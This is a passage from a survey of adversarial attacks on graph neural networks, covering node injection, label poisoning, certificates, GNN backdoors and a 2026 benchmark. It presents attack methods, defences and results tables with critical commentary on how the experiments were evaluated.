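OPTI starts from scratch for every target, so Tao and colleagues trained a neural network, G-NIA, to do the same job in one pass. Its inputs are a summary of the target and the surrogate's weights for the true class and the most likely wrong class. The network generates the fake node's features, then uses them to score the target and its neighbours as places to attach the node. Training updates the network using the attack's loss on the surrogate model. Once trained, G-NIA works on targets that were not in its training data and is about 500 times faster than OPTI.

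G-NIA made a GCN misclassify 99.9% of the Reddit test posts and 98.8% of the test products. In a harder experiment, it used one fake node with more links to attack groups of three nearby targets, and the misclassification rates were 92.6% on Reddit, 95.4% on the products and 63.5% on Citeseer.

The next table shows how often two unknown models were wrong when G-NIA planned its attacks on a GCN.

| Model | Attack | Reddit | Products | Citeseer |
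|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | none | 8.5% | 24.3% | 21.1% |
| GAT | G-NIA | 94.6% | 95.0% | 36.5% |
| APPNP | none | 6.7% | 18.6% | 19.9% |
| APPNP | G-NIA | 99.9% | 99.1% | 28.9% |

The attack transferred almost perfectly on Reddit and the product graph but poorly on Citeseer, probably because their features differ. The first two have continuous features, and the attacker could set every entry to any value between the lowest and highest in the data. Citeseer has binary word features and a cap on the number of words. The near-perfect rates therefore depend on feature vectors that, like those of Lei and colleagues, may not correspond to any text.

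### Why added nodes lower homophily

Chen and colleagues measure homophily without labels, by comparing a node's features with those of its neighbours:

$$h_u = \cos\left( X_u,\; \sum_{v \in \mathcal{N}(u)} \frac{X_v}{\sqrt{d_u d_v}} \right)$$

Here $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of neighbours of $u$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when the angle between them is more than 90°.

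An invented example shows why injection lowers this value. Suppose each paper has two features, where the first is evidence for the target's true topic and the second is evidence for a wrong one, and a model scores papers by subtracting the second from the first. The target has features $(3, 1)$. A real paper on the wrong topic has features $(1, 3)$, which give it a score of −2 and a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the target. An attacker who can choose any features might inject a node with $(-3, 3)$. This node scores −6, so it does three times as much damage, but its similarity to the target is −0.45.

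A defender who deletes every edge between nodes with a similarity below zero would remove the injected node's link and keep the link to the real paper. Chen and colleagues proved that, for a linear GCN and idealised features, each step of optimising an injected node's features never increases its similarity to its target and usually reduces it. Under those conditions, a suitable similarity filter makes injection no more harmful than the edge attack it started from.

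Their remedy for the attacker, called the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO), rewards fake nodes for resembling their neighbours:

$$\max_{G'} \; \mathcal{L}(G') + \frac{\lambda}{m} \sum_{w \,\text{new}} h_w$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's loss on the attacked nodes and $\lambda$ sets how much resemblance counts. A fixed limit on similarity would not work as well, because ordinary optimisation drives the fake nodes so far from their neighbours that the limit would rule out all their links.

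The experiments tested evasion attacks in an inductive setting, with a GCN as the surrogate. The table gives the best accuracy that any model in each group retained. Models in the first group filter edges by similarity, and those in the second are robust models strengthened further with techniques such as adversarial training. Both attacks optimise the fake nodes' features, but PGD attaches the fake nodes at random, while TDGIA looks for vulnerable nodes to attach them to.

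| Attack | Cora, similarity filters | Cora, strengthened models | arXiv, similarity filters | arXiv, strengthened models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 87.3% | 70.8% | 71.4% |
| PGD | 83.1% | 85.7% | 68.2% | 71.1% |
| PGD with HAO | 52.6% | 78.0% | 55.4% | 68.7% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 85.7% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 57.0% | 79.5% | 49.4% | 63.6% |

Without HAO, the filters stopped most of the attack. With it, the best filter on Cora was less accurate than a network that ignored the edges, which scored 61.8%. The strengthened models stayed much more accurate.

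A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack stealthier but less damaging to an undefended GCN. Averaged over all the models tested on Cora, defended and undefended, HAO lowered accuracy under PGD only from 61.1% to 56.6%.

GANI seems compatible with this account, even though it lowers homophily on purpose and still gets past Jaccard. It lowers homophily as measured by class labels, whereas Jaccard checks features. A fake paper made of common words probably shares some of them with papers on many topics, so the filter is unlikely to delete its links. Fang and colleagues object that HAO protects only local resemblance, and that its fake nodes may still be detectable from their degrees or the range of their features.

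### Learning from the model's answers

OPTI and G-NIA compute gradients on a surrogate model. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (Ju, Fan and colleagues, 2022) queries the real model instead. The attacker knows the graph and its features but not the model's weights or the training labels, and adds nodes to attack a trained GCN.

There are more than $10^{41}$ ways to choose 20 words from a vocabulary of 1,000, too many to score one by one. Ju and colleagues' attack, GA2C, trains one network to generate a fake node's features and another to choose its links. The reward after each link is the rise in the attacked model's loss, measured against its original prediction, plus a bonus if the prediction changes. A third network estimates the total reward still to come, and training makes a choice more likely if it turns out better than estimated.

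The table gives the GCN's accuracy with one or three fake nodes per target. Each fake node had about as many links and words as an average real one. AFGSM chooses links and words with an approximate gradient. Both AFGSM and G-NIA had to use a surrogate model.

| Attack | Cora, 1 | Cora, 3 | Citeseer, 1 | Citeseer, 3 | PubMed, 1 | PubMed, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 81.5% | 70.3% | 70.3% | 79.0% | 79.0% |
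| Random | 81.1% | 80.2% | 70.2% | 69.1% | 79.0% | 77.2% |
| G-NIA | 75.2% | 69.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% | 70.2% | 57.2% |
| AFGSM | 74.6% | 66.3% | 65.2% | 54.8% | 71.5% | 59.3% |
| GA2C | 70.8% | 57.1% | 62.6% | 51.8% | 61.3% | 52.8% |

GA2C needs the model's probabilities to compute this reward. When Ju and colleagues based the reward on accuracy instead, three fake nodes per target reduced accuracy on Cora only to 71.3%. The attack also needs many queries. Training stops after 100 rounds without improvement, so if each round covers all 1,000 test nodes, those rounds alone take at least 100,000 queries.

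*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks*, published in July 2026, keeps this general design and timing. Its attack, TIRBA, queries a trained model for prediction scores without access to the model's architecture or weights. To narrow the search for features, it finds the class with the second-highest score for the target and steers the fake node's features towards that class's average. Removing this guidance weakened the attack more than removing any other component did.

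The next table shows the percentage of targets that a GCN misclassified after the attacker added one node with one link. G²A2C is a successor to GA2C.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | PubMed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| TDGIA | 28.6% | 41.2% | 25.8% | 70.0% |
| G²A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
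| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

TIRBA was also the strongest attack on the three other GNNs tested, and it reached 94.0% against GAT on PubMed. The PubMed results call for caution, because one random node raised the GCN's error rate by 39 points, while random injection had no effect on a GCN on the same graph in Ju and colleagues' experiments. PubMed's features are word weights rather than ones and zeros, so fake nodes with much larger entries than real papers could have overwhelmed their neighbours' features.

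TIRBA's features raise a similar question on the other graphs, because its published formula produces values between 0 and 1 instead of a definite list of words. The formula also penalises going over the word budget but does not forbid it.

The paper presents TIRBA as a way to choose features and links together, but each new node's first link always goes to the target. The attacks in the table give each new node only one link, so TIRBA's lead there came entirely from the features. The experiments included no defended models, so TIRBA has not been tested against the similarity filters that stopped PGD and TDGIA.

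## Corrupting labels and planting backdoors

A label-poisoning attack changes the known classes of some training nodes and leaves the edges and features unchanged. The budget is usually a share of the labels. Like edge poisoning, this is a bilevel optimization problem.

In *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024) point out that labels often come from crowdworkers, automated processes or web pages that nobody has checked. Saved predictions are no defence against poisoned labels, because the labels are already false when the owner trains the first model.

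### Why a few labels matter

The standard split of Cora has one label for every 19 papers, so each label has a lot of influence. Lingam and colleagues tried every possible single label flip on a small piece of Cora-ML with 93 papers, three topics and 19 training labels. The worst flip lowered a GCN's accuracy from 81.3% to 64.4%, averaged over ten splits. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) reports that one flip cut a GCN's accuracy by 50% on a social network of karate club members.

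A GCN combines the words of a labelled paper with those of its neighbours in the graph before it learns from the label, so a false label trains it to associate the wrong topic with the neighbours' words as well as the paper's own.

### Flipping labels in label propagation

The effect is easiest to calculate for label propagation, which has no learned weights. Liu, Si and colleagues (2019), in *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning*, attacked a version with two classes, written as +1 and −1. Each unlabelled node's score is the weighted average of its neighbours' scores, while labelled nodes keep their labels. The solution is

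$$\hat y_u = K y_l, \qquad K = (D_{uu} - S_{uu})^{-1} S_{ul}$$

where $S$ holds the weights of the links, $D$ has each node's total weight on its diagonal, and the subscripts $u$ and $l$ select unlabelled and labelled nodes. Entry $K_{ij}$ is the share of label $j$ in the score of node $i$.

In a chain $p$–$a$–$b$–$q$ with equal weights, where $p$ has the label +1 and $q$ has −1, the score of $a$ is $\frac{2}{3}(+1) + \frac{1}{3}(-1) = \frac{1}{3}$ and the score of $b$ is $-\frac{1}{3}$. Flipping the label of $p$ makes both scores −1, so the prediction for $a$ changes.

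Because $K$ does not depend on the labels, the attacker computes it once and can then test any set of flips with a single multiplication. This removes the inner training problem, but the attacker still has to choose which labels to flip, and there are more than $10^{57}$ ways to choose 30 labels out of 1,000.

Liu and colleagues tried two shortcuts for choosing which labels to flip. A greedy search flips one label at a time, each time choosing the one that does the most damage. A probabilistic search gives each label a probability of being flipped, uses gradients to adjust these probabilities to increase the expected error, and then flips the labels with the highest probabilities. The greedy search tended to get stuck when the budget was large.

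On images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7, flipping three labels reduced accuracy from 98.46% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. More labels gave some protection, since with 1,000 labels the attacker needed about five flips to reach the same error rate on the digits and about 30 on rcv1, a collection of news stories. Hiding the true classes of the unlabelled items did not help the owner, because an attacker who used predicted classes instead chose almost exactly the same flips.

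None of these datasets came with edges. Liu and colleagues built each graph from the features, with stronger links between more similar items, so the results may not carry over to citation networks.

### Making a GNN linear in its labels

A GNN has weights to learn, so its predictions have no such simple formula. LafAK, a 2020 attack, gets around this by removing the ReLU from a two-layer GCN, as Nettack does, and replacing the usual training loss with squared error, which has an exact solution.

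LafAK handles only two classes at a time. Lingam and colleagues extended the idea to any number. Let $\hat X = \hat A^2 X$ be the mixed features, and let $H$ be the matrix of possibly false labels, with one row per labelled node and a 1 in the column of its class. The surrogate's scores for the unlabelled nodes are then

$$\hat Y_u = M H, \qquad M = \hat X_u \left(\hat X_l^{\top} \hat X_l + \lambda I\right)^{-1} \hat X_l^{\top}$$

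where $\lambda$ limits the size of the weights. $M$ plays the same role as $K$ in label propagation. It depends on the graph and the features but not on the labels, so the attacker again computes it only once.

The attacker wants to lower the total score that the unlabelled nodes give to their true classes. Changing label $l$ from class $a$ to class $b$ changes this total by

$$\sum_{u:\, y_u = b} M_{ul} \; - \sum_{u:\, y_u = a} M_{ul}$$

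Suppose a labelled theory paper has a total influence of 6 on the unlabelled theory papers and 1 on the unlabelled neural-network papers. Relabelling it as a neural-network paper changes the total by $1 - 6 = -5$.

The effect of each flip does not depend on the others, so the attacker can find the worst false class for each label, sort the labels by damage and flip the top ones. Lingam and colleagues prove that a linear program also finds the optimum. This solution is optimal only for the surrogate and for this objective, which rewards lowering the scores of nodes that the model already misclassifies.

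A variant replaces the linear GCN with a neural tangent kernel (NTK), a table of similarities between nodes that describes how an extremely wide network learns. The entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ measures how much a training step on $j$ would change the output for $i$. With the kernel in place of $\hat X$, the same formula approximates a GCN that keeps its ReLU.

Lingam and colleagues also built a meta-gradient attack that trains the actual GCN for 15 steps and differentiates through the training, as Metattack does for edges.

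### Six flaws in earlier tests

Before testing these attacks, Lingam and colleagues examined how earlier researchers had tested theirs. They found six flaws:

- The validation set was much larger than the training set, with 500 labels against 140 on Cora-ML. A real owner would train on the larger set.
- Papers did not report how much results varied between data splits.
- They tested only undefended models.
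- Every class had the same number of training labels, although the classes differ in size.
- The owner kept settings chosen for clean labels instead of tuning the model on the poisoned ones.
- The validation labels were always clean.

Some of these flaws exaggerated the damage. Switching from equal classes to random sampling changed the results of learned attacks by up to 17%. Tuning helped too, even though the owner tried only 20 combinations of settings. With a budget of 5% or 15%, the gradient attack of Liu, Huang and Yi, in *Adversarial Label Poisoning Attack on Graph Neural Networks via Label Propagation*, then did no more harm than random flips. (It changes each chosen label to whichever false class has the highest number in the dataset, and that numbering is arbitrary.)

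An owner who has clean validation labels could train on them and discard the rest. A GCN trained on 20 clean labels per class was 85.3% accurate on Cora-ML, whatever the attacker had done to the other labels. Lingam and colleagues therefore poison all the available labels and let the owner divide them into training and validation sets.

The next table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under the old test and the corrected one. A 5% budget is seven of the 140 training labels.

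| Attack | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LafAK | 66.4% → 76.4% | 67.3% → 74.0% | 58.9% → 67.5% | 55.9% → 63.5% |
| Linear surrogate, two classes | 66.8% → 76.6% | 60.8% → 69.5% | 53.9% → 59.8% | 49.1% → 55.6% |
| Meta-gradient | 61.8% → 79.8% | 59.5% → 73.4% | 58.3% → 65.8% | 50.3% → 61.6% |

Every attack looks weaker in the corrected test, and the ranking changes. With a 5% budget, the meta-gradient attack went from being the strongest of the three, by about five points, to the weakest. Its label flips seem to have been fitted to one untuned model. An earlier workshop version, *Pitfalls in Evaluating GNNs Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2023), reports a difference of up to 19.37% on Cora-ML after the corrections.

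The most effective attack overall used a linear surrogate and flipped labels only between the two most common classes. This is surprising because an attacker who can use every class can also make those flips. With a 10% budget, the unrestricted attack did more damage to an untuned GCN, reducing accuracy to 67.0% compared with 70.4% for the restricted one. It did less damage once the owner tuned the model, apparently because the wider choice of flips let it overfit to the surrogate. For random flips, changing all of a class's false labels to the same wrong class provably does the most harm. False citations follow the same pattern.

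The linear attack also works on large graphs. On the arXiv graph, flipping 5% of the 90,941 training labels reduced accuracy to 48.2%, while random flips left it at 66.9%. The attacker doesn't need to know the edges. On Cora-ML, an attacker who saw only the features and linked each paper to its 20 most similar ones did about as much damage with a 15% budget as LafAK did with the real graph.

### Proving that no set of flips can succeed

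A certificate proves that no attack within the budget can change a prediction, whereas a model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to a better one. Sabanayagam and colleagues produced the first exact certificates for neural networks against label poisoning. "Exact" means that whenever the certificate fails, a successful attack exists.

For two classes, the method works as follows:

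1. Replace the GNN with an infinitely wide version. If the owner trains it with a suitable loss, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. The predicted class of node $t$ is the sign of $\sum_i y_i \alpha_i Q_{ti}$, where $y_i$ is a label of +1 or −1, $Q$ is the NTK, and training chooses each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and a constant $C$.
2. Replace the training step with the conditions that hold at its solution.
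3. Rewrite the products of unknowns as linear inequalities. Let $\tilde y_i$ be a possibly flipped label and $z_i$ a stand-in for the product $\alpha_i \tilde y_i$. The program keeps $z_i$ between $-\alpha_i$ and $\alpha_i$ and adds two conditions, $\alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde y_i)$ and $\alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i)$. A label of +1 makes the right side of the first condition zero, which forces $z_i = \alpha_i$. A label of −1 does the same to the second, which forces $z_i = -\alpha_i$.
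4. Give the resulting mixed-integer linear program to a standard solver, which finds the most damaging labels.

Zügner and colleagues had ruled out the second step for edge attacks, partly because a neural network has too many parameters. The kernel avoids that difficulty because training fits one number per labelled node instead of thousands of weights.

A certificate can cover a single prediction or, if it is collective, the whole test set. Suppose the attacker may flip one label, and flipping $p$ would change the prediction for one node while flipping $q$ would change it for another. Neither prediction can be certified by itself, but the attacker can't make both flips, so a collective certificate guarantees that at least one of the two predictions stays the same.

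The following table gives the share of test predictions that the collective certificate guarantees will survive. The graph contains the two largest classes of Cora-ML, with ten training labels per class.

| Model | 1 flip | 2 flips | 3 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 86.4% | 55.6% | 46.8% |
| GCN without ReLU | 88.8% | 63.2% | 49.6% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 45.6% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 48.4% |
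| MLP, which ignores edges | 66.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% |

The MLP was the least robust model in the table under label poisoning, even though changing edges cannot affect it. Edges help here, probably because mixing features along them makes papers on the same topic resemble each other, so the correct labels nearby can outweigh a false one. The ranking of the GNNs is less certain, because it changed from graph to graph and the GCN's results varied by 6 to 11 points between runs.

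The share of safe predictions fell quickly at first and then levelled off. For the GCN without ReLU, it dropped by 25.6 points between one flip and two, but by only 0.8 points between four flips and five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found similar plateaus on several other graphs and could not explain them.

The guarantee is strict only for infinitely wide networks. It holds with high probability for very wide ones, but offers little assurance for a GCN with 16 hidden units. The program also needs three yes-or-no variables for every labelled node, which limits the method to graphs about the size of Cora-ML or Citeseer.

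### Training on deliberately false labels

Bissessur, Bal and Muehlebach (2026), in *Contrastive Adversarial Training for Robust Graph Neural Networks under Label Poisoning*, offer a defence that scales better but proves nothing about attacks they did not test. Their method, CoLAT, repeats four steps during training:

1. Update the classifier on the current labels.
2. Update a separate detector, which gives each node a list of numbers. Its loss pulls linked nodes together if they have the same label and pushes them apart if they do not.
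3. Score each labelled node by how badly it fits with its neighbours.
4. Change the labels of the worst-fitting nodes to whichever class most increases the classifier's loss.

The last step adds false labels so that the classifier learns not to depend on any single label. This step can also accidentally restore a true label.

The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML under two attacks from Lingam and colleagues. The first uses the NTK and two classes, and the second, SMulti, can use every class. PIGNN is an earlier defence against random label errors.

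| Attack | Training | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTK | ordinary | 76.8% | 64.7% | 53.8% | 46.3% |
| NTK | PIGNN | 79.9% | 67.3% | 51.6% | 45.8% |
| NTK | CoLAT | 83.1% | 77.7% | 66.9% | 53.4% |
| SMulti | ordinary | 75.9% | 66.7% | 49.3% | 35.6% |
| SMulti | PIGNN | 78.9% | 74.5% | 69.1% | 48.9% |
| SMulti | CoLAT | 82.3% | 78.8% | 74.7% | 67.4% |

CoLAT was also slightly more accurate than ordinary training when all the labels were clean (83.8% against 82.7%). Its lead was less consistent on other datasets. On Citeseer, PIGNN was more accurate than CoLAT against SMulti at 5% and 20%, by nearly eight points at 20%. On Actor, a heterophilous graph, CoLAT was slightly worse than ordinary training under most of the NTK attacks, as expected of a method that treats disagreement with neighbours as suspicious.

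Bissessur and colleagues attribute part of the gain to repaired labels, but their own example makes this doubtful. SMulti had corrupted 28 labels on Cora-ML. CoLAT restored ten of them, gave seven others a different wrong class and changed 13 labels that had been correct. That leaves 31 false labels, three more than before, yet accuracy rose by 12 points. The benefit must come mostly from which labels are false, or from how the labels keep changing during training.

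These tests used attacks planned against simplified, undefended models. An attacker who knew about CoLAT could choose false labels that agree with their surroundings, for instance by giving several neighbouring papers the same wrong topic.

### Backdoors

A backdoor attack tries to leave the model's accuracy unchanged, because an owner who checks the model against trustworthy labels may notice a drop. The attacker makes the model learn to predict a chosen target class whenever a node carries a particular pattern, called a trigger. The trigger is usually a small group of extra nodes. A fraudster with a working backdoor could make any account pass as honest by attaching a few fake accounts to it.

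Backdoor attacks are evaluated by attack success rate, the share of triggered test nodes that the model assigns to the target class, and clean accuracy, the model's accuracy on nodes without a trigger.

*Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Ma and Dai, 2026) describes the usual backdoor method, in which the attacker attaches triggers to some training nodes and changes their labels to the target class. These nodes have little in common except the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trigger with that class. After training, the attacker attaches a trigger to any node they want the model to misclassify.

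The first backdoor attack on GNNs to tailor its triggers took a different route. In Xi, Pang and colleagues (2020), in *Graph Backdoor*, the attacker does not poison the owner's data but publishes a pre-trained GNN with altered weights. The owner downloads it, adds a classifier and trains the result on their own task. If $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original GNN, $f_\theta$ the altered one, $h$ the owner's classifier and $m(G; g)$ the graph $G$ with trigger $g$ inserted, the attacker wants

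$$h(f_\theta(m(G; g))) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad h(f_\theta(G)) = h(f_{\theta_0}(G))$$

The first condition sends every graph with a trigger to the target class $y_t$, and the second keeps all other predictions as they were.

The attacker does not know $h$, so the attack, called GTA, works on the embeddings that the GNN passes to $h$. It alternates between adjusting the GNN's weights so that clean graphs keep their original embeddings and adjusting the trigger so that graphs containing it get embeddings like those of the target class. A small neural network generates a separate trigger for each graph, which makes the triggers more effective and harder to recognise than one repeated pattern.

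This description fits tasks such as classifying molecules, where each item is a whole graph. In transductive node classification, all the nodes share one graph, but each prediction still depends on a limited neighbourhood. The attacker can therefore treat that neighbourhood like the molecule and replace a small piece of it with a trigger, close enough to the target node for the GNN to use it.

The attack was less reliable on transductive tasks than on inductive ones. Xi and colleagues report success rates above 69.1% on transductive tasks, with clean accuracy falling by less than 2.4 points, and above 91.4% on inductive tasks, with a fall of less than 1.4 points. A likely reason is that a node in a large graph keeps many genuine neighbours, which dilute the trigger's effect.

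*Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2023) returned to poisoning the training data. Zhang and colleagues report that their attack, UGBA, adds a constraint that makes the generated triggers harder to notice while keeping the success rate high.

### Backdoors with correct labels

UGBA still has to change labels. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic when experts assign the labels and a company stores them securely, as with records of fake accounts on Twitter. In a clean-label attack, the attacker may attach triggers only to training nodes that already belong to the target class, and the labels stay correct.

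This makes the model less likely to learn the trigger. If a paper on diabetes carries a trigger and the label "diabetes", the model can predict the label from the paper's own words and neighbours without using the trigger.

Zhang and colleagues adapted three earlier attacks to this rule and added ERBA, a clean-label attack that uses random graphs as triggers. The next table gives the success rate on PubMed, followed by clean accuracy. DPGBA is a 2024 attack.

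| Attack | 100 poisoned nodes | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERBA | 22.2% / 85.6% | 22.5% / 85.2% | 23.0% / 85.0% |
| GTA, adapted | 38.4% / 85.1% | 38.9% / 85.0% | 38.7% / 85.2% |
| DPGBA, adapted | 64.2% / 85.2% | 64.1% / 85.1% | 64.2% / 84.7% |
| UGBA, adapted | 71.1% / 85.3% | 71.4% / 85.1% | 71.5% / 84.8% |

Tripling the number of poisoned nodes made almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues call all these results poor, although a 71% success rate could be useful to a fraudster with several accounts. A hundred poisoned nodes is only 0.5% of PubMed, but the standard split labels just 20 nodes per class, so this experiment requires far more labels than usual.

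To see whether the models were using the triggers, the researchers looked for the nodes that mattered most to each prediction on Cora. Trigger nodes made up 42.4% of the top three under UGBA and only 12.3% under ERBA. They also prove an upper limit on the chance that a node with a trigger gets the target class:

$$\Pr\left(f(v) = y_t\right) \le 2d \, \exp\left( -\frac{\deg_v \, (1-\gamma)^2 \, \lVert \mu_{y_t} - \mu_{y_v} \rVert^2}{2 d S^2} \right)$$

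Here $d$ is the number of features, $S$ is the largest feature value, $\gamma$ is the trigger's share of the important nodes, and $\mu$ is the average feature vector of a class. The limit rises with $\gamma$, which supports the idea of making triggers more important. But it explains little about ordinary citation data. With Cora's 1,433 binary features, the limit cannot fall below 1 for a paper with fewer than 16 links, even if the trigger has no importance and the two classes share no words.

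Their attack, BA-Logic, makes the trigger important in two ways. It first chooses training nodes of the target class that a clean GCN finds hard to classify, using the score

$$U(v) = 1 - p(y_t \mid v) - \sum_{j} p(y_j \mid v) \ln p(y_j \mid v)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model is uncertain. With three classes, a paper that gets 95% for the target class and 3% and 2% for the others scores 0.28. One that gets 40%, 30% and 30% scores 1.69. The attacker prefers the second paper because its content is weak evidence of its class, so the model is more likely to rely on the trigger.

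BA-Logic then trains a neural network to produce a trigger from each node's features. Training minimises the loss for the target class minus a weight $\beta$ times the trigger's importance to a surrogate GNN. The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture or control any labels. Zhang and colleagues report that, under the clean-label rule, BA-Logic succeeds more often than the earlier attacks.

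### Triggers on a fixed graph

Zhang and colleagues work in the inductive setting, where the model must handle nodes and edges added after training, so attaching a trigger at that stage is not unusual.

On a strictly fixed graph, saved predictions defeat a trigger attached after training, as they do any evasion attack.

A backdoor has one advantage over ordinary evasion if the owner retrains after the trigger appears, because the poisoned training nodes are still in the graph and the new model can learn the same association again. The attacker could also attach triggers to both the training nodes and the targets before the owner trains the model. The graph would then not need to change after training, and saved predictions would already contain the attacker's chosen class. But the attacker would have to pick the targets in advance, which gives up the main attraction of a backdoor and turns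 the attack into targeted poisoning.

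## How strong the attacks are when tested alike

Researchers have usually tested each new attack on their own choice of targets, budgets, data splits and models, so the published success rates do not show which attack is strongest. In a benchmark published in May 2026, Ngo and colleagues ran seven attacks on single nodes under the same conditions. They used six graphs, four undefended GNNs and nine defended ones, and counted 453,461 experiments. (Their abstract mentions eight defences, but the body of the paper and the results cover nine.)

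### Test conditions that change the result

Many researchers have copied how Zügner and colleagues chose their 40 targets for Nettack, half by margin and half at random. Such a sample contains few well-connected nodes, because citation graphs have few of them. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets per run, all classified correctly before the attack. They chose the ten with the most edges, the ten with the fewest, the ten with the widest margins, the ten with the narrowest, and ten at random.

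If an attack fools 17 of these 50 targets but only one of the ten best-connected, leaving out those ten would raise its success rate from 34% to 40%. In the benchmark, selecting targets partly by degree lowered success rates by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by 15 points on PubMed.

The next table shows how often attacks succeeded on target nodes of different degrees. The rates are averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over the four undefended GNNs, whose weights stayed fixed.

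| Edges the target had | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% |
| 5 | 61% | 47% |
| 10 | 31% | 35% |
| 15 | 18% | 1% |

The decline is uneven. On Cora the rate climbs back to 47% for targets with 12 edges, perhaps because so few targets have exactly that many. Attacks that changed features instead of edges fooled the models on 95% of low-degree targets and 12% of high-degree ones.

The victim model's settings also matter. Many earlier tests used a GNN with fixed settings, whereas a real owner would tune the model first. Ngo and colleagues tried 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN on each data split and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. Tuning changed attack success rates by between −16 and +19 points, and the average size of the change was about five points. Tuned models were generally easier to fool on Cora and Citeseer, but a tuned GraphSAGE was harder to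 fool on PubMed. Tests on untuned models can therefore understate or overstate an attack's strength.

A single data split can produce a lucky result, and a weak baseline can make any attack look good. Ngo and colleagues report that the GOttack paper did not repeat its tests on different random splits, and that the PR-BCD paper never compared the attack with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs. (They also write that the Nettack paper tested only a GCN, which is wrong, since it tested CLN and DeepWalk as well.)

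### One to five changed edges

In the main comparison, each attack used an undefended surrogate model to choose its changes, regardless of which model was then tested. The next table shows the percentage of targets misclassified on Cora. GNNGuard is a defence that weakens or removes edges between nodes with dissimilar features.

| Attack | GCN, evasion, 1 edge | GCN, poisoning, 1 edge | GCN, poisoning, 5 edges | GNNGuard, evasion, 1 edge | GNNGuard, poisoning, 1 edge |
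|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND (baseline) | 13.20 | 15.47 | 34.67 | 6.27 | 6.93 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 29.33 | 63.73 | 8.40 | 9.60 |
| FGA | 27.87 | 30.00 | 65.07 | 6.67 | 7.47 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 33.33 | 63.20 | 8.40 | 10.27 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 31.73 | 58.53 | 6.80 | 6.93 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 33.47 | 63.07 | 6.80 | 7.47 |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 32.80 | 63.73 | 8.13 | 8.93 |

The six published attacks are similar in strength. Their one-edge results against the GCN had standard deviations of about 4 to 7 points across splits and runs, so a lead of one or two points is too small to rank them. Nettack's lead over GOttack after retraining is only 0.14 points, or one target in 750.

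Nettack, an eight-year-old attack, had the best average rank in poisoning on the three homophilous graphs, across all four undefended GNNs and all budgets from one to five edges. FGA came second. PR-BCD did well against the GCN, the same kind of model it used as a surrogate, but its changes transferred less well to other GNNs. With five changed edges and retraining on the citation graph Cora, PR-BCD fooled PNA, a GNN that combines several ways of pooling neighbours, on 59% of targets, while Nettack fooled it on 75%.

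GraphSAGE was the most resistant of the undefended models. Averaged over the homophilous graphs and all five budgets, Nettack made it misclassify 48% of targets after retraining, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three.

### Why Nettack looked stronger in 2018

In 2018, Nettack left only 1% of targets correctly classified by a GCN on Cora-ML. In the benchmark, Nettack with one edge change made the GCN misclassify only a third of targets. These results are consistent because the 2018 attack was allowed more changes, equal to the target's degree plus two. Ngo and colleagues allowed at most five changes to any target, which is usually too few to cause a well-connected node to be misclassified.

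Other conditions differed. In 2018, Nettack could change words as well as edges, no group of targets was chosen for high degree, and Cora-ML is a different graph from Cora. The 2018 targets were nodes that the surrogate classified correctly, but the GCN misclassified 10% of them before any attack.

Adding one false edge is also much less likely to change a node's correct class than making all the changes the 2018 budget allows. The benchmark's one-edge rates are therefore better evidence that the models are weak, although its targets include 20 chosen for having few edges or narrow margins.

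### A baseline that trains no model

L1D-RND, the baseline that Ngo and colleagues introduced, uses only degrees and features. For each change, it tosses a coin:

1. To add an edge, it draws a random sample of nodes not linked to the target and picks the one with the highest degree.
2. To delete an edge, it draws a random sample of the target's original neighbours. It removes the link to the neighbour with the largest total feature values, counting that neighbour's own neighbours too.

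The baseline ignores classes, so it often links a paper to another on the same topic. A GCN gives well-connected neighbours less weight in each mixing step. Both facts probably help explain the baseline's weak results against the GCN on Cora.

It was the strongest attack against GRAND, a defended model. GRAND randomly blanks out features during training, spreads the rest along the edges over several steps, and trains a network to give consistent predictions on the different versions. The table shows the percentage of targets on Cora that GRAND misclassified with its weights fixed.

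| Attack | 1 edge | 2 edges | 3 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 34.1 | 63.5 | 71.1 |
| Nettack | 12.7 | 30.0 | 39.9 |
| PR-BCD | 14.4 | 21.7 | 27.2 |
| FGA | 11.9 | 14.4 | 16.7 |

After retraining, L1D-RND fooled GRAND on 70% of targets with three changes. With the same budget, the strongest of the seven attacks fooled an undefended GCN on 59%. GRAND looks fairly robust when tested only with the published attacks.

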